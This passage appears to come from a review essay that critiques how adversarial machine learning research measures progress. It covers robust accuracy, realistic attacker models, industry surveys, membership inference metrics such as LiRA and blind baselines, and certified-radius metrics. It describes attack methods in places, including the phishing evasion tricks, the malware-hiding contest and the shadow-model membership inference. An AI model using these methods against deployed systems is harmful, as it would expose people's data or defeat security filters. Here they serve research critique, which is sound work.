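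Here $\text{acc}(h,P)$ is the accuracy of model $h$ under attack $P$, and $\text{acc}^*(P)$ is the best accuracy any model can reach, which the team estimates by adversarial training. A second version of the score uses the lowest ratio instead of the mean. Suppose a model scores 60% under an L∞ attack where the best possible accuracy is 75%, and 5% under a warping attack where the best is 50%. The ratios are 80 and 10, so its average score is 45 and its worst-case score is 10. The ranking also measures how sharply accuracy drops when an attack becomes slightly stronger than the one used in training.

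Average scores had improved, but in the worst case all 16 models did worse than random guessing. This result depends on which attacks are included, since adding one can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it. Papers such as *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still cite the finding, but there is little sign that the ranking has become a standard test for new defenses. This may be partly because a researcher has to run 180 attacks to get a score, and a defense that does well on one norm may still score poorly.

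Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, kept the norm budget but replaced the attacker with chance. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random change δ within the budget leaves the answer correct:

$$\text{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

The same model can score very differently on the two measures. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scored 0% under AutoAttack but 97.64% under random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, close to the usual 8/255. Adversarial training with PGD raised the AutoAttack score to 46.34% and the random-noise score to 99.63%. Training on random noise raised the random-noise score to 99.12% but left the AutoAttack score at 0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness, because adversarial training already improves it.

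That conclusion depends partly on which images are counted. PRBench averages this probability only over images that a model classified correctly without noise. The PGD-trained network got 83.83% of clean images right and the ordinary one 94.85%. Multiplying each network's average by its clean accuracy shows that, under the small noise, the ordinary network is right on about 93% of all images and the PGD-trained one on about 84%. The PGD-trained network does better only when the noise is stronger. At 0.12, it is right on about 80% of images, compared with about 45% for the ordinary network. Someone who expects a little random noise and no attacker would do better with the ordinary network.

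Researchers have published ways to estimate probabilistic robustness since 2019, but Zhang and colleagues knew of only four studies that had designed training methods to improve it. Researchers have put far more effort into robust accuracy.

### When passing the pixel test is necessary

Researchers who use norm tests can reply that they never meant them to cover everything. As Carlini argued, an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones. If $S$ is the set of changes in the pixel test and $T$ is a larger set that contains it, then

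$$\text{robust accuracy on } T \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy on } S.$$

On this view, a good score on the pixel test is necessary but not sufficient for broader robustness. Jacobsen and colleagues still called norm robustness "a useful benchmark task" after showing which failures it misses. Goodfellow saw the norm as a way to copy an image's label to slightly changed versions of it, not as a model of human perception. He wanted any replacement either to label more images or to model a real threat better.

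The argument holds only if every change in $S$ preserves the true label. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, people saw a new digit in 21 of the 100 images that the program altered. A model that always agreed with people would change its answer on those 21, so its robust accuracy on that sample could be at most 79%. The MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues scored 89.3% at the same budget. The sample is small, but it suggests that a higher score had already stopped being an improvement for this network. At 0.4, the handmade changes succeeded on 88% of digits, so a model cannot both score high and agree with people.

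The argument is much stronger for a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because most changes within that budget leave the class recognizable. It also depends on the attacker being able to make those changes, and not everyone who might want to fool a model can.

Even where the argument holds, it doesn't justify ranking models by the pixel test. In the table from Laidlaw and colleagues, the L∞-trained model scores 49.0% under the L∞ attack, compared with 28.7% for the perceptually trained model. Under all four attacks, the L∞-trained model scores only 1.0%, compared with 27.8%. Both models meet the necessary condition to some degree, but the one with the higher L∞ score is far less robust to the wider set of attacks.

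## Do the attackers in the papers resemble real ones?

A limit on pixel changes describes a security threat only if some real attacker has to stay within it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for such an attacker in 2018. Many defense papers never stated what the attacker was allowed to do, so the team inferred the rules from the papers' tests. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, changes it by no more than ε in some Lp norm, and succeeds if the model then gives a wrong answer.

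Spammers don't work like that, because they write their own messages. Gilmer and colleagues therefore sorted attackers by how much freedom they have over the input.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody could detect | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past a copyright filter |
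| Any input that wouldn't make people suspicious | A banned visitor who wears a disguise to get past face-recognition cameras while guards are watching |
| Any input that carries certain content | A spammer whose message has to advertise something, or a malware author whose program has to run |
| Anything at all | A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

The standard rules come closest to the first row, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing product or service that fits it. Attackers often gain from being subtle, because they can deny what they did or keep doing it for longer. But if a subtle change doesn't work, they can try an obvious one or start from a different input. People watching a pirated boxing match, for example, will put up with a cropped picture. The team called its examples rough sketches and accepted that a case for the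 first row might still turn up.

### The stop sign

Defense papers often justified their rules with the example of an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car doesn't recognize it and drives into the intersection. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down works every time, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows them over. A classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well isn't clearly an improvement.

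They found similar problems with other attack scenarios. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras could alter a license plate so that software misreads it, but a clear spray that overexposes the photograph would also stop a person from reading the plate. Someone could alter a check so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but the bank would reverse the payment once a teller compared the image with the transaction.

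The stop sign argument applies less to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed for months, since somebody will soon put a fallen sign back up. But even that attacker doesn't need a small Lp change, because stickers and scratches can alter many pixels by a large amount and still look like ordinary vandalism.

### What 88 security papers tested

Researchers at security conferences might be expected to pay more attention to real attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) checked whether they did. The team, which included people from Meta and the security company Norton, searched papers from the four leading computer security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and kept 88 that attacked or defended machine learning systems. Two team members independently read each paper and answered the same twelve questions about it.

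Of the 88 papers, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% used images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. The team also reported that 80% ran their experiments on "benchmarks", meaning models that the researchers had built themselves, some with private data. The other 20% tested a model that people use in practice. About four in five papers treated the target as a model alone, without the software that normally surrounds it, and 27% never mentioned what an attack or a defense would cost.

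These numbers show a mismatch, but not that robust accuracy caused it. Limited access may also explain it, since companies rarely let outsiders test their systems, while public images and neural networks are free to download. None of the 88 papers attacked a system that runs out of its users' sight, such as a social network's spam filter. The share of papers that used images also fell from over 75% in 2019 to about half in 2021, so researchers were evidently able to move to other data while the pixel test was still standard for images.

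### What attackers did

Apruzzese and colleagues compared these papers with several real cases. The first was spam on Facebook, where a spammer has to get past four layers of defense. The first three look for automated behavior, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, using the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. Spammers earn very little from each post, so they have to post a lot, which makes them easier to catch in the earlier layers. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. An attack that sends thousands of test posts and learns from the answers would have trouble getting started.

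The second case involved phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company's detector used several image classifiers to look for copied logos and login forms. In July 2022, it gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most targeted websites. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that looked like possible attempts to fool the detector. The attackers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Some left the logo out. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

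None of the 100 pages showed clear signs of a gradient attack, but the researchers couldn't rule one out, because a finished page doesn't reveal how someone made it. The sample also contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would not include an attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

The third case was a 2021 contest in which people altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The altered pages had to look the same on screen. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector, and the organizers ranked them by how many queries they had sent.

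| Place | Queries | Last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 42 |

Research papers often measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it uses, and by that measure the winners did best. But the winning team had two people and finished on the last day, while one person working alone took third place and finished in 12 days. The fourth team probably did the least work, because it automated its queries. A criminal who pays for labor and isn't short of queries might prefer one of the lower-ranked attacks. The winners also said they had planned an attack that used more queries until they saw how few the leader had used, so the scoring rule affected their choice of method.

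In a malware contest the year before, the best detector stopped 77% of the programs that attackers submitted. The winning attackers got all 50 of their malicious programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program. They pointed out that they hadn't needed any of the complex techniques from research papers.

Defenders can respond to what attackers do in practice. Gilmer and colleagues praise an early spam filter by Sculley and colleagues, who noticed that spammers were misspelling suspicious words and designed it to handle the misspellings. The filter would still have failed against a worst-case attacker, but it dealt with an attack that was common at the time.

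### How much access do attackers get?

A realistic attacker also needs some way to reach the model. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could see and do, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack. Poisoning and backdoor attacks tamper with the training data. Evasion attacks fool a finished model with an altered input, as in the pixel test. The other three steal a copy of the model or extract information about its training data.

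All six attacks were possible against at least some of the systems, but papers often gave the attacker too much access. A white-box evasion attack needs the model itself and a way to submit inputs, and outsiders had both in only 4.1% of cases. A black-box evasion attack needs access to inputs and outputs but not the model, and outsiders had that access in 34.6% of cases. About a quarter of respondents said outsiders had no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

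The number of queries was another mismatch. The table compares the query limits respondents reported with the number of queries that eleven published black-box attacks needed.

| Number of queries | Respondents whose systems allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
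| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few systems have a limit in that range, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more, and the last three limits in the table add up to about 24% of respondents. An attack that needed only a handful of queries could reach up to 44%. Making attacks more efficient is therefore useful, but the existing ones already cover more than half of the systems that accept queries.

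Poisoning research had a similar gap. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Respondents usually took either a much smaller or a much larger share of their data from public sources. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could directly access their training data. However, almost half took a model from someone else and trained it further, and that model may already contain a backdoor.

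The respondents also worked with smaller inputs than the standard image tests use. Just over half had fewer than about 1,000 values per input, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture, and datasets like ImageNet were rare. Most of the respondents' companies were in Europe or North America, and the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities. The answers cover only the access that respondents knew about, and a thief who copies the model from a company's server has white-box access even if the company never meant to allow it.

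### How often do attacks happen?

An earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 practitioners about attacks that had already taken place. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had got around their AI systems, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave answers too vague to classify.

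Three of the five cases were evasion. In one, job seekers flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two evasion cases involved image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The remaining two cases were poisoning. In one, workers who labeled training data feared that automation would replace them, so they delayed or sabotaged the labeling. None of the five descriptions mentions a small, calculated change to an input.

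Apruzzese and colleagues also found little in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. In August 2022 it held over 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

Attacks of this kind were apparently rare, but the evidence doesn't show how rare. Victims may not notice a successful attack, and companies have reasons not to disclose the ones they notice. The field also moves fast, and the phishing pages and both surveys date from 2022 and 2023, so they are a poor guide to what attackers do in late 2026.

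### Realistic data is not enough

Switching from pictures to malware and spam may not be enough to make research realistic. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers from the same four conferences that used machine learning for security tasks such as detecting malware. They looked for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. More than half the papers made, at least in part, the mistake of testing their systems only in a laboratory.

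More than half of the security papers also had an inadequate threat model. They often ignored the possibility that an attacker might target the machine learning itself, even though they were building detectors that criminals would try to evade. This differs from the problem Gilmer and colleagues described, in which defense papers studied attackers who probably didn't exist.

A familiar metric can also hide a poor result on realistic data. Arp and colleagues trained a well-known type of Android malware detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. It found 96.4% of the malicious apps. When they took the malicious apps from Google's store too, it found only 84.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned to recognize where an app came from. Overall accuracy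 fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because there were ten harmless apps for every malicious one. With that mix, a detector that called every app harmless would score about 91%.

### Should security assume the worst?

The usual argument for studying unrealistic attackers is that security has to prepare for the worst case. Engineers who assume that the attacker knows everything about a system don't have to worry about what might leak. Arp and colleagues recommend white-box tests for this reason, and Apruzzese and colleagues agree that researchers may reasonably assume the attacker has perfect knowledge. The re-tests that broke so many image defenses support this view.

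In a published exchange with Apruzzese and colleagues, a reviewer said it is reasonable to test whether a defense holds up against attackers who can only send queries, but unsafe to rely on a defense that works only because attackers don't know what it does. The team accepted this but thought it unfair to reject a paper just because its attacker has limited knowledge, if such attackers are the likely ones.

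The worst-case argument justifies letting the attacker know everything about the model, but it doesn't justify the other standard rule, which lets the attacker change each pixel by only 8/255. A real worst case would include every change the attacker could make.

Gilmer and colleagues showed this on the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, which had resisted all attacks within its L∞ budget. They let the attacker freely change the background around a digit, which leaves the digit easy to read, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also tried drawing a line across the picture at a random angle. This attack used no knowledge of the network and typically needed about six attempts to cause a mistake.

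An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Defenses that lower accuracy on unaltered images make this attack easier. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the 2026 comparison with RobustBench was right on 99.5% of these images, so an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average, compared with about 16 for the top robust model, which was right on 93.68%.

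Goodfellow, one of the team, disagreed with the others on this point, and the paper includes his objection. He thought the number of mistakes a model makes usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and reuse them. The fast gradient sign method picks out one change among countless possible ones, and on an undefended model that change nearly always works. An attacker can exploit such a predictable mistake more easily than many scattered ones. He also thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker is either never or always present, and he wanted researchers to choose models by approximating the conditions in which people will use them.

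His objection is a good reason not to judge security by clean accuracy alone, but also to find out the conditions of use, which researchers hadn't done for most defense papers.

### Could future attackers be stronger?

Attackers may use simple tricks only because they still work. If defenders blocked those tricks, gradient attacks might become worth the effort, and it would be useful to have defenses ready. Apruzzese and colleagues allow that real attackers may already compute gradients, although nobody can prove it yet, and they call for better ways to investigate attacks after the fact.

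Whether attackers switch methods depends on the resources each one requires. In a 2022 online discussion that the team reprinted, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why his company should prioritize adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past detection. He wrote that calculating the altered input took fewer resources than building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving a recognizable pattern. Battista Biggio, who had published one of the first gradient attacks, agreed that Lp norms were not very useful for malware, but he thought that an automatic search over realistic changes to a program could still reveal weaknesses.

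Berlin's argument depends on the cost of engineering, which has probably fallen because AI models have become much better at writing software since 2022. But cheaper programming also makes simple attacks cheaper, so a rise in attacks would not necessarily mean a rise in gradient attacks. Even an attacker who did compute gradients would have no reason to stay within a pixel budget. The prospect of stronger attackers is therefore a better reason to test a wide range of changes than to improve scores at 8/255.

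### Science instead of security

Some researchers, including Szegedy and colleagues, never claimed to be stopping criminals. A small change that alters a network's answer is interesting whether or not anyone would use it in an attack. Gilmer and colleagues considered this a respectable reason to study small changes and encouraged researchers to present such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. In a footnote, Goodfellow added that such basic research might later help with real security problems.

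But many defense papers had made a stronger claim. The team quoted one that called small changes a "major security concern in real-world applications". A paper that gives security as its reason needs an attacker who would behave as it assumes, and scientific curiosity can't substitute for one.

The two aims also require different measurements. According to Gilmer and colleagues, many of the papers that studied adversarial examples without a security motive didn't report a robustness score, because their goal was to explain the mistakes and they had no defense to rank. A paper whose main result is a few more points of robust accuracy is harder to justify by either aim, unless it also explains why the model improved or shows that the gain holds against changes a real attacker might make.

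## Did new measures redirect research on privacy leaks, certified defenses and backdoors?

Robust accuracy remained the headline metric for image classifiers even after researchers had documented what it missed. Many researchers studying privacy leaks did switch to a new headline metric after a critique in 2021, so work from before and after the switch can be compared. By contrast, critics of the usual measure for certified defenses proposed replacements in 2024, and backdoor researchers have always needed two numbers but often report only one.

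### Guessing what was in the training data

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular example was in a model's training data. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that the person has HIV. Developers also run these attacks on their own models to check for leaks.

The simplest attack works because training lowers a model's loss on the examples it learns from. The attacker computes the loss on an example and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. Researchers usually scored such attacks by balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing scores 50%.

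Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that this average hides what matters for privacy. Suppose the test set has 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. A broad attack flags 6,000 of the members but also 4,000 of the non-members. It classifies 12,000 of the 20,000 records correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 60%. A narrow attack identifies 100 members with certainty and guesses at random on the other 19,900 records. On average, it classifies 100 + 9,950 = 10,050 records correctly, for a balanced accuracy of only 50.25%.

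The narrow attack looks almost worthless by this metric, yet it has exposed 100 people with certainty. Anyone the broad attack flags can plausibly deny the result, because 40% of its flags are wrong.

Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Most attacks give each record a score, so evaluators can raise the threshold until, say, only 0.1% of non-members exceed it, which allows ten false positives in the example. The narrow attack still finds its 100 members, a true positive rate of at least 1%. If the broad attack gives all its flagged records the same score, evaluators can keep only about 25 of them, 15 correct and ten wrong, for a true positive rate of 0.15%.

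Many papers had reported the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. The AUC has the same weakness as balanced accuracy. It averages over all false positive rates, including those at which a flag is weak evidence of membership, so the broad attack has an AUC of 60% and the narrow one 50.5%.

### How the ranking of attacks changed

On a CIFAR-10 network that classified 92% of new images correctly, the simple loss attack had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. Carlini and colleagues looked at the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, and found that only 48% of them were. Of the 1% with the highest loss, none were. The attack could show that an image had not been in the training data, but revealing that usually doesn't harm the person concerned.

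A single confidence threshold is an unreliable test of whether a network trained on an image, because some images are easier to classify than others. A network might be 99% confident about a clear photograph of a truck whether or not it trained on it, so high confidence isn't evidence that it did. For an odd photograph, the network might be 95% confident if it trained on it but only 30% confident if it didn't, so high confidence is strong evidence that it did.

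The team's own attack, LiRA (short for Likelihood Ratio Attack), measures this difference for each image. The attacker trains up to 256 shadow models, which imitate the target model, on random halves of the available data. Each image is therefore in the training data of half the shadow models. The attacker records each model's confidence $p$ in the image's correct label, rescales it to $\phi=\log(p/(1-p))$, and fits one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the image and another to the rest. The attack then compares how well the two curves explain the target model's value:

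$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each curve. A large Λ means the target model behaves like the models trained on the image. The table compares LiRA with seven earlier attacks on CIFAR-10.

| How the attack decides | Balanced accuracy | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
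|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all images | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Change in loss when noise is added | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| A separate threshold for each class | 59.5% | 0.1% |
| A network trained on shadow models' outputs | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Loss compared with that of models that never saw the image | 59.1% | 1.3% |
| A separate threshold for each image | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Guesses only about unusual images | 53.5% | 2.2% |
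| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Among the earlier attacks, the one with the lowest balanced accuracy has the highest true positive rate. A 2019 attack that sets a separate threshold for each image has lower balanced accuracy than two 2021 attacks that use added noise and class thresholds, but a far higher true positive rate at low false positive rates. Balanced accuracy had therefore made two years of work look like progress when the attacks had become worse by the new measure. It had also understated the benefit of adjusting for each image's difficulty, which LiRA depends on.

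### How far later papers followed

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) write in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that researchers now agree on using the true positive rate at an extremely low false positive rate. Among the 13 influential attacks they review, three early ones had false positive rates between about 3% and 99%, whereas LiRA and three others have results at false positive rates of 0.1% or below.

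Some new attack papers treat the measure as standard. *LeakBoost* (2026) calls it the convention and reports the AUC only as a supplement. *ImpMIA* (2025) shows that attacks with similar AUCs can perform very differently at a low false positive rate. Its attack and a rival both had an AUC of about 0.81 on CIFAR-10, but at a false positive rate of 0.01%, its attack found 2.76% of members and the rival found 0.11%.

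Other papers have only partly adopted the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. *BudgetLeak* (2025), which attacks systems that look up documents before answering, reports the true positive rate at 0.1% false positives alongside accuracy and AUC. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) allows 1% false positives, ten times the rate in *BudgetLeak*. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) lists five standard measures but sets no low false positive rate. These papers are not a systematic sample, so they can't show what share of the field has switched.

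Small datasets limit how strict the test can be. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) applied it to genetic records from 13 members and 103 non-members. With that sample, a 1% limit on false positives allows one false alarm, and a true positive rate of 7.69% means the attack found one member. A 0.1% limit would need at least 1,000 non-members to allow a single false alarm. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) recommends reporting results at 1%, and at 0.1% or lower where the sample is large enough.

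The right measure also depends on why someone runs the attack. A publisher looking for copyrighted books in a training set may accept false alarms to avoid missing a book, since people can check the flagged titles. For such uses, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes limiting the share of members missed and measuring how many non-members the attack rules out.

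### When a low false positive rate is still too high

Test sets usually contain as many members as non-members, but outside the laboratory most candidates may be non-members. Jebreel and colleagues therefore calculate precision, the share of flags that are correct, when a proportion $p$ of candidates are members:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

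Suppose an attack correctly flags 1% of members (the true positive rate, or TPR) and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members (the false positive rate, or FPR). If half the candidates are members, its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 91%. If only a tenth are members, precision falls to about 53%. With that more realistic mix, just 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset in the review reached the 95% precision that Jebreel and colleagues required. Some of the others lacked the numbers needed to judge them.

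The choice of target models also made many attacks look strong. Of the 37 combinations with enough information, 27 involved models that were over ten percentage points more accurate on their training data than on new data. Such models are easier to attack because they behave differently on members and non-members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data.

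Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. One reason they give is the computation needed to train many shadow models, which matters less to a company auditing its own model than to an outside attacker. Carlini and colleagues had called for re-testing old conclusions about defenses with stronger attacks, and *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) built on LiRA to examine how researchers evaluate defenses.

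### Test sets that gave the answer away

Applying the new measure to language models raised a different problem. A fair test needs members and non-members drawn at random from the same collection. Developers often keep their training data secret and seldom set aside a matching sample, so researchers assembled test sets after a model's release. One popular test set, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members, so an attack can score well by recognizing how old a text is.

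Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this with "blind" attacks that don't use the model at all. On WikiMIA, one attack labeled a text a member unless it mentioned a date from 2023 or later. It found 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, more than the best published attack. A classifier based on word counts did even better. Blind attacks beat the published ones on all eight test sets in the paper, including these four.

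| Test set | False positive rate allowed | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Research papers from many years against one later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI, images with captions | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

All these results use true positive rates at limited false positive rates, so using that measure didn't prevent the problems caused by a bad test set. It may even make some flaws matter more. The members and non-members in LAION-MI were chosen to be hard to tell apart on average, but Das and colleagues found that certain characters, including some Russian letters, appeared much more often in the members' captions. An attack needs only a few such giveaways to score well at a low false positive rate.

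Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, identified at least ten new attacks evaluated on test sets of this kind. Meeus had helped introduce the approach a year earlier, and his team had tried to avoid the problem by matching the books' original publication dates. A word-counting classifier still separated the books almost perfectly, because Project Gutenberg had changed its standard text at the beginning and end of each file. The classifier's AUC was still 0.89 after the first and last tenth of each book were removed.

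The team then tested attacks on data from the Pile, a public training collection with a random split between training and test texts. No attack did significantly better than guessing, including five recent ones whose designers had reported improvements. The attacks may be weak, but the task is also poorly defined on web text, because texts outside the training data can overlap with texts in it. An earlier analysis had found that Wikipedia articles outside the training data shared an average of 32.5% of their seven-word sequences with articles in it. Removing the overlapping texts can create a new bias, because the ones that remain are unusual.

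Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training over 4,000 language models on random samples and running LiRA on them. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way. For the largest, which had about a billion adjustable weights, the AUC was 0.553. Hayes and colleagues used the AUC as their main measure because true positive rates over a wide range of false positive rates are harder to display. Milad Nasr worked on both this paper and the 2021 paper that argued against the AUC, so even a proponent of the new measure has not used it exclusively.

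Researchers are starting to adopt the blind test. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also runs its attack on a second model that never trained on the suspected data, and counts only the difference in accuracy as evidence of a leak. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows why this comparison is necessary. Its test compared 13 research papers that a model had not been trained on with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The paper also recommends reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate for claims about individual documents. In a controlled experiment, its best method confidently identified only 48 of 1,982 research papers in the training data.

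### How a certified radius works

Robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack, as the many broken defenses showed. Certified defenses avoid this by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Randomized smoothing is the most popular such method that relies on random sampling. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and answers with the label that the underlying model gives most often. If that label has probability $p$ under noise of standard deviation σ, then the answer can't change for any alteration with an L2 size below

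$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The radius is zero at $p=0.5$ and grows as $p$ approaches 1. With σ = 0.25 and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. In practice, researchers estimate a cautious lower bound for $p$ from noisy copies, usually 100,000 of them, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

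The formula assumes that a single rival label takes up all the remaining probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that a version that also uses the runner-up label's probability can sometimes give a positive radius even when $p$ is below 0.5.

From 2020, many papers ranked methods by average certified radius, the mean of $R$ over the test images, with wrongly classified images counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) object in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that it rewards tiny improvements on easy images. With σ = 0.25, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 on an easy image increases its radius from 0.58 to 0.93, a gain of about 0.35. A harder image with $p=0.9$ contributes 0.32, so the model could misclassify that image and still improve its average. An even harder image with $p=0.6$ contributes only 0.06, so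 the same gain would outweigh the loss of five such images.

A classifier that gives every image the same label can achieve any average radius if the evaluator tests enough noisy copies of each image. Sun and colleagues compare such a classifier, on two equally common classes, with a useful model that has $p=0.9$ on every image. With σ = 1 and 50 copies per image, the constant classifier has an average radius of 0.565, compared with 0.544 for the useful model. With 100 copies, the useful model's radius is larger, at 0.756 to 0.750, but with 200 the constant classifier's is larger again, at 0.913 to 0.909.

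### Did the radius steer training?

Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten claimed a new best result. Of those ten, seven based the claim only on average certified radius, and three showed improvements at every radius they tested.

The table shows how CIFAR-10 accuracy changed at σ = 0.5. An image counts toward accuracy at a given radius if the model classifies it correctly and the proof covers at least that radius.

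| Training method | Average certified radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% |
| CAT-RS (2023) | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| Designed by Sun and colleagues to favour easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% |

The newer methods do much better at large radii, which is progress for anyone who needs protection against larger changes. But they classify fewer images correctly overall, which the average radius doesn't show. In CAT-RS, easy images gave an average training signal 4.28 times as strong as hard ones did, compared with 0.45 times in plain noise training.

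Sun and colleagues designed the last method in the table as a demonstration. They discarded hard images partway through training, showed the model easy images more often, and searched for noise that would still fool it on the easy ones. The method had the highest average radius in their CIFAR-10 comparison. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the largest gain that earlier methods had made over plain noise training, depending on σ.

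Their experiment shows that neglecting hard images is enough to raise the metric, but not that the metric caused earlier researchers to neglect them. SmoothAdv had already sacrificed some accuracy at small radii in 2019, a year before any paper reported the average. The metric may still have encouraged the trend, because a method could fail on more and more hard images and still rank first.

Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best accuracy at each radius, or the full distribution of $p$ over the test images. Some papers had already avoided the average certified radius, but for reasons other than its flaws. The survey covers papers only through 2024, so it can't show whether the critique has changed later work.

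### What a certificate doesn't guarantee

Better reporting of radii would not fix a more basic problem, which Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. A certificate shows how far an input is from one that would get a different label, but not whether the current label is right or whether someone has altered the input. If an attacker has already made a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the model may certify the wrong answer.

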